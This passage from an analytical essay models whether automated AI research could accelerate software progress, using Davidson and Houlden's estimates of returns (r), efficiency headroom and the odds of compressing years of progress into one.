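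They could not keep it going for long if the headroom is small. In the model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero when software can't improve any further. A 24-fold headroom, the top of the combined estimate for short contexts, is 4.6 doublings. If r starts at 1.5, it drops below 1 once costs have fallen about threefold. If it starts at 2, it drops below 1 after a fivefold fall, and the pace of progress peaks only about 20 percent above where it began. Even with a 220-fold headroom, the top of the range for long contexts, that peak would be 35 percent above the starting pace.

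Software progress also makes models more capable. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a doubling of training efficiency is worth about two software doublings. Half a doubling comes from running the resulting model with less computing power, and the other one and a half from its greater ability. If running costs could not fall, the same improvement would be worth a quarter less, which would lower the median r from 1.2 to 0.9. The loop would then be slightly more likely to slow down than to speed up, but most of the range above 1 would remain.

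Capability may also have much more room to grow. Davidson and Houlden guess that training could become between a million and 10 quadrillion times more efficient before it reaches its limits. By this they mean getting far better models from the same computing power. They think there could be much less room to reduce the computing power needed for the same ability. Under these assumptions and with a fixed stock of chips, they give about a 60 percent chance that AI would make more than three years' worth of progress in less than a year. That estimate depends on the upper limit of efficiency, which is largely guesswork.

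Each new level of ability also creates new room to cut costs, because the first model to reach it usually costs far more to run than it needs to. A minimum cost for today's abilities would limit how many copies of today's models a lab could run, but automated researchers could still cut the cost of newer models.
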